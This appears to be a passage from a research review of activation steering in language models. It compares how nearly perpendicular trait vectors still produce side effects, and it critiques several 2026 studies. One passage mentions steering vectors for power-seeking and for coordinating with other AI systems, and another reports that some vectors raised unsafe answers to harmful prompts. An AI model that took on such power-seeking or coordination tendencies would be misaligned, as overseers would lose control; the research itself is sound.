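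Among the tenth of effects that the forecast predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68, 78 and 71 per cent of cases. Always guessing the more common sign was right in 50 to 58 per cent. The cosine was almost as accurate as the forecast, at 66, 75 and 67 per cent, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. However, the cosine can be used only for behaviours that have a working steering vector.

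The forecast flagged only about a fifth of the large effects, but it got the sign of those right at least 90 per cent of the time. A behaviour's average response to other controls is a better guide to the size of an effect, but measuring it requires steering data. The scores also need caution because, although a second language model agreed closely with the first, a blind human rater's rankings met the researchers' standard of agreement for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

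### Personality vectors made perpendicular

The vectors in that study were not perpendicular by design. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested perpendicular ones directly. They computed vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits in LLaMA-3-8B and Ministral-8B, then compared the original vectors with five modified sets:

- soft whitening, meant to reduce all the overlaps together;
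- greedy orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each vector its overlap with those before it;
- selective orthogonalisation, which does this only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value;
- soft projection, which subtracts half the overlap from those pairs;
- symmetric orthonormalisation, which makes all the vectors perpendicular at once, without favouring any of them.

A language model graded questionnaire answers from 1 to 5 on each trait. The table gives the difference between steering a trait up and steering it down, followed by the largest side effect. O, C, E, A and N stand for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

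| Steered trait | LLaMA, original | LLaMA, orthonormal | Ministral, original | Ministral, orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; N −3.5 | 2.9; N −3.0 | 3.3; A 3.3 | 3.1; A 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; N −2.9 | 2.9; A 2.6 | 2.2; N −2.0 | 2.4; A 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; N −3.1 | 3.0; N −2.5 | 3.1; A 3.3 | 3.3; A 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3; C 2.8 | 3.7; N −3.1 | 2.7; N −3.3 | 2.8; N −2.3 |
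| Neuroticism | 3.1; A −3.1 | 3.2; A −3.1 | 0.7; E −1.2 | 0.1; E −1.1 |

Making the vectors exactly perpendicular only reduced the average size of the largest side effect from 3.1 to 2.9 points in LLaMA and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. In both models, that side effect was still nearly as large as the intended effect.

Steering strength fell less than the paper's abstract suggests. The orthonormal vectors kept 83 to 94 per cent of the original signal, and the average intended effect stayed at about 3.1 points in LLaMA and fell only from 2.4 to 2.3 in Ministral. Fluency fell more, from 5.0 in the group's earlier work to about 4.4 when steering openness up, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering it down.

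These side effects may look worse than they would in ordinary use. No shift on a five-point scale can exceed 4, so an intended effect of 3 has little room to grow, while side effects can keep increasing as the steering gets stronger. Judging by the fractions in the detailed results, each number seems to average only eight to ten answers, so differences of a few tenths between schemes are weak evidence, but side effects of 2 or 3 points are not.

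In LLaMA, greedy orthogonalisation made the controls for conscientiousness and extraversion work backwards, shifting their own traits by −3.0 and −3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the damage to the order of subtraction. But subtracting overlaps cannot reverse a vector, because if d has length one and p is the part removed, then (d − p)·d = 1 − |p|², which is never negative. The retained signal went as low as −1.00, an exact reversal, so the more likely cause is their use of QR decomposition, a matrix routine that can return vectors with their signs flipped.

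With its sign restored, the conscientiousness control would raise its own trait by 3.0 and change neuroticism by only 0.1, whereas the original vector changes neuroticism by −2.9. It would still lower extraversion by 2.3. Two sets of perpendicular vectors for the same five traits can therefore have quite different side effects, and we can't use their angles to choose between them.

### Five traits and one axis

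Yap started with vectors that were already close to perpendicular. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap trained read-outs for five traits on the features of sparse autoencoders, then used each autoencoder's decoder to convert the read-out weights into steering vectors.

The paper lists the cosines of four pairs:

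| Pair of vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and tool use | 0.074 |
| Autonomy and risk calibration | 0.086 |
| Tool use and risk calibration | −0.065 |
| Autonomy and deference | 0.034 |
| All other pairs | below 0.06 |

Only the tool-use and risk vectors are added at the same layer, so only the angle between them can be interpreted directly. The vectors in every other pair are added at different layers, so they pass through different numbers of later layers.

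The effects were much less distinct than the vectors. The next table gives them in standard deviations, at the same multiplier for every vector.

| Vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
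| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector changed another trait at least as much as its target trait. Yap concludes that all five mainly move the model along one axis, from deferring to the user to acting alone. Even the deference vector made the model less deferential, and the persistence vector made it less persistent. The vectors still differed in the kind of action they produced. With the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, applied more strongly, 88 per cent were web searches.

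The scoring exaggerates the shared axis. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user a question, and as deferential if it asks at least one, so the two scores are exact opposites. A run in which the model uses no tools also counts as autonomous. Yap points out that tool use and risk-taking come from separate counts and also rose under every vector, which is better evidence for a shared axis.

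The tool-use and risk vectors also show that a read-out's accuracy is a poor guide to how its vector steers the model. The two read-outs used the same autoencoder at the same layer and explained almost the same share of the variance in their labels, 0.792 and 0.795. They were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.017 in the autoencoder's feature space. At high strength, the tool-use vector raised the average number of tool calls, excluding questions to the user, from 0.3 to 4.0 per task. The risk vector mostly stopped the model from asking questions, and the model did not take other actions instead.

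Yap calls the risk direction "causally inert", meaning that it predicts the trait but does not help to produce it. That is too strong for the vector as a whole, which had the joint-largest effect in the table, though not the effect its read-out predicted. We therefore can't conclude that either of two read-outs is a usable control just because both are accurate and they are perpendicular.

### Does the coupling mirror the population?

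The side effects of steering might simply reflect correlations among people. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) considered this possibility for two axes from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. They wrote 600 dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and measured the probability a model gave to each answer. They used half of the dilemmas to derive the steering vectors and the other half to test them.

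The entanglement ratio is the size of the movement along the unintended axis divided by the size of the movement along the intended one. It was 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.77 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.81 for Qwen-3-4B. Adding a prompt that described a person from the target country lowered the ratios to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74, respectively. Steering also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 2 to 4 percentage points.

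In the human survey, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474 across countries. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this dependency. The direction of the coupling fits, but the correlation and the entanglement ratio measure different things. If the axes have equal variances, a correlation of 0.474 predicts a shift of 0.474 on one axis for each unit on the other, well below the entanglement ratios of 0.72 to 0.81. Unequal variances would raise one slope and lower the other, but their product would still be 0.474², or 0.22, whereas a ratio of 0.77 in both directions would give 0.59. The entanglement ratio also uses absolute values, so random movement raises it. In addition, a correlation between national averages can differ from one between individuals.

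Ong and colleagues' results are evidence against mirroring as a general explanation. A correlation is symmetric, so on its own it cannot produce effects with opposite signs. They also compared steered with unsteered text. In ordinary answers, the strongest common factor explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance in the 67 scores, whereas the strongest pattern in the cross-effects explained about 64 per cent. The behaviours are thus much more strongly linked under steering than in ordinary answers. Correlations in the training data may still determine which behaviours go together. A direct test would be to change those correlations and retrain the model, as Träuble and colleagues did with images.

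### Where control improved

Steering can be made more selective. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy, its warmth also fell. They then tried to suppress sycophancy and raise warmth at the same time. The sycophancy score is the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer, and the warmth score is the percentage on which it preferred the warm answer.

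| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by adding the vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by adding in orthogonalised coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting orthogonalised coordinates to targets | 51.5 | 43.0 |

With sycophancy held at 51.5, the new methods raised warmth from 30.0 to 42.0 or 43.0. This recovers about 40 per cent of the warmth that the unsteered model lost under plain addition. The sycophancy vector strongly affects warmth, with little effect in the other direction.

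The part of an activation in the plane of the two steering vectors can be written as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the orthogonalised coordinates. Changing a coordinate still adds the original steering vector, so adding −1 to z₁ and 1 to z₂ is the same as adding −u₁ + u₂ directly. The improvement must therefore come from how much of each vector is added.

With targets, how much of each vector the method adds depends on the activation. Suppose u₁ = (1, 0) stands for sycophancy, u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for warmth, and the targets are z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1. The activation (0.5, 0.4) has coordinates (0.2, 0.5) along u₁ and u₂, so the method adds −1.2u₁ + 0.5u₂. The activation (1.6, 0.8) has coordinates (1, 1), so the method adds −2u₁ and no warmth. This avoids pushing a coordinate further when it has already reached its target.

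Tests on other traits suggest that setting targets matters more than orthogonalising. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of another. For traits with overlapping vectors (cosines from 0.62 to 0.87), the average variation was 1.51 when they added vectors. Setting targets without orthogonalising reduced it to 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the trait they set second, an average of 0.67. With orthogonalised coordinates it was 0.83 in either order, so orthogonalising removed the dependence on order but did not reduce the average interference further.

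Wealth-seeking and short-sightedness are an even clearer example. Their vectors have a cosine of only 0.03, yet the wealth score still varied by 0.57 as the strength of the short-sightedness vector changed. Setting targets lowered this variation to about 0.22, with or without orthogonalising. The gains were also less consistent in Qwen3-8B, where the new method widened the average range over which users could steer one trait from 0.54 to 0.69 when the other trait was low, but narrowed it from 0.62 to 0.38 when the other was high.

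In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence for nearly perpendicular personality vectors. They built a vector for each end of each Big Five trait and combined the vectors by addition and subtraction. On a personality benchmark, LLaMA-3-8B steered this way scored 9.60 out of 10, almost the same as a model with further training, which scored 9.61. The benchmark measures whether each intended trait appears, so a model could score high even if steering had large side effects.

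Feng and colleagues did measure a side effect in a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, where they kept an "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied a "compassionate" one. Agreeableness rose by about 5.3 points out of 100 per unit of strength, while extraversion rose by only 0.6. The result held at five neighbouring layers. The side effect was about 0.11 of the intended effect, compared with 0.66 for the same two traits with the orthonormal vectors in LLaMA.

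The two experiments cover very different ranges. In the Qwen experiment, agreeableness started near 91 out of 100, so its vector could raise it only a little, and the outgoing vector had already raised extraversion to between 80 and 85. Bhandari and colleagues varied agreeableness across most of its scale. The Qwen result is good evidence that this pair can be nearly independent over a small range, but it tests only one pair.

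Feng and colleagues also found side effects outside personality. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3 per cent of a set of harmful prompts. The "inventive" vector raised this to 29.8 per cent and the "careless" vector to 29.1 per cent, while the "nervous" vector lowered it to 21.1 per cent.

### What the angle between two vectors can mean

Different steering vectors can have the same effects on behaviour. In the linear approximation, adding v changes the score for behaviour j by ⟨Wv, rⱼ⟩. If a vector n has ⟨Wn, rⱼ⟩ = 0 for every measured behaviour, v and v + n have the same effect on the scores. Measuring 67 behaviours gives at most 67 independent constraints on v. In a model with 2,048 activations per token, such as Yap's, v can therefore vary in at least 1,981 independent directions without changing its effect on the scores.

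Adding an undetected direction to two steering vectors can make them perpendicular without changing any measured effect, as with the spare dimension in the linear model. It can also make perpendicular vectors overlap. For example, suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and n is an undetected unit vector perpendicular to both. Then v₁ + n and v₂ + n have a cosine of 0.5.

Measured behaviour alone therefore cannot determine the angle between two controls. The vectors in such a family may still not be equally good, because real models are only approximately linear, and a large n might make the text incoherent or change something that nobody scored.

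The angle between two steering vectors is definite once someone fixes the method for computing them, the data, the layer and the inner product. For example, the vectors for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AI systems have a cosine of 0.87, which shows that the two sets of examples shifted Llama 2's activations in similar ways. This is a good reason to check whether steering one behavior affects the other. The examples for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness shifted the activations in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0.03, but that did not justify skipping the check.
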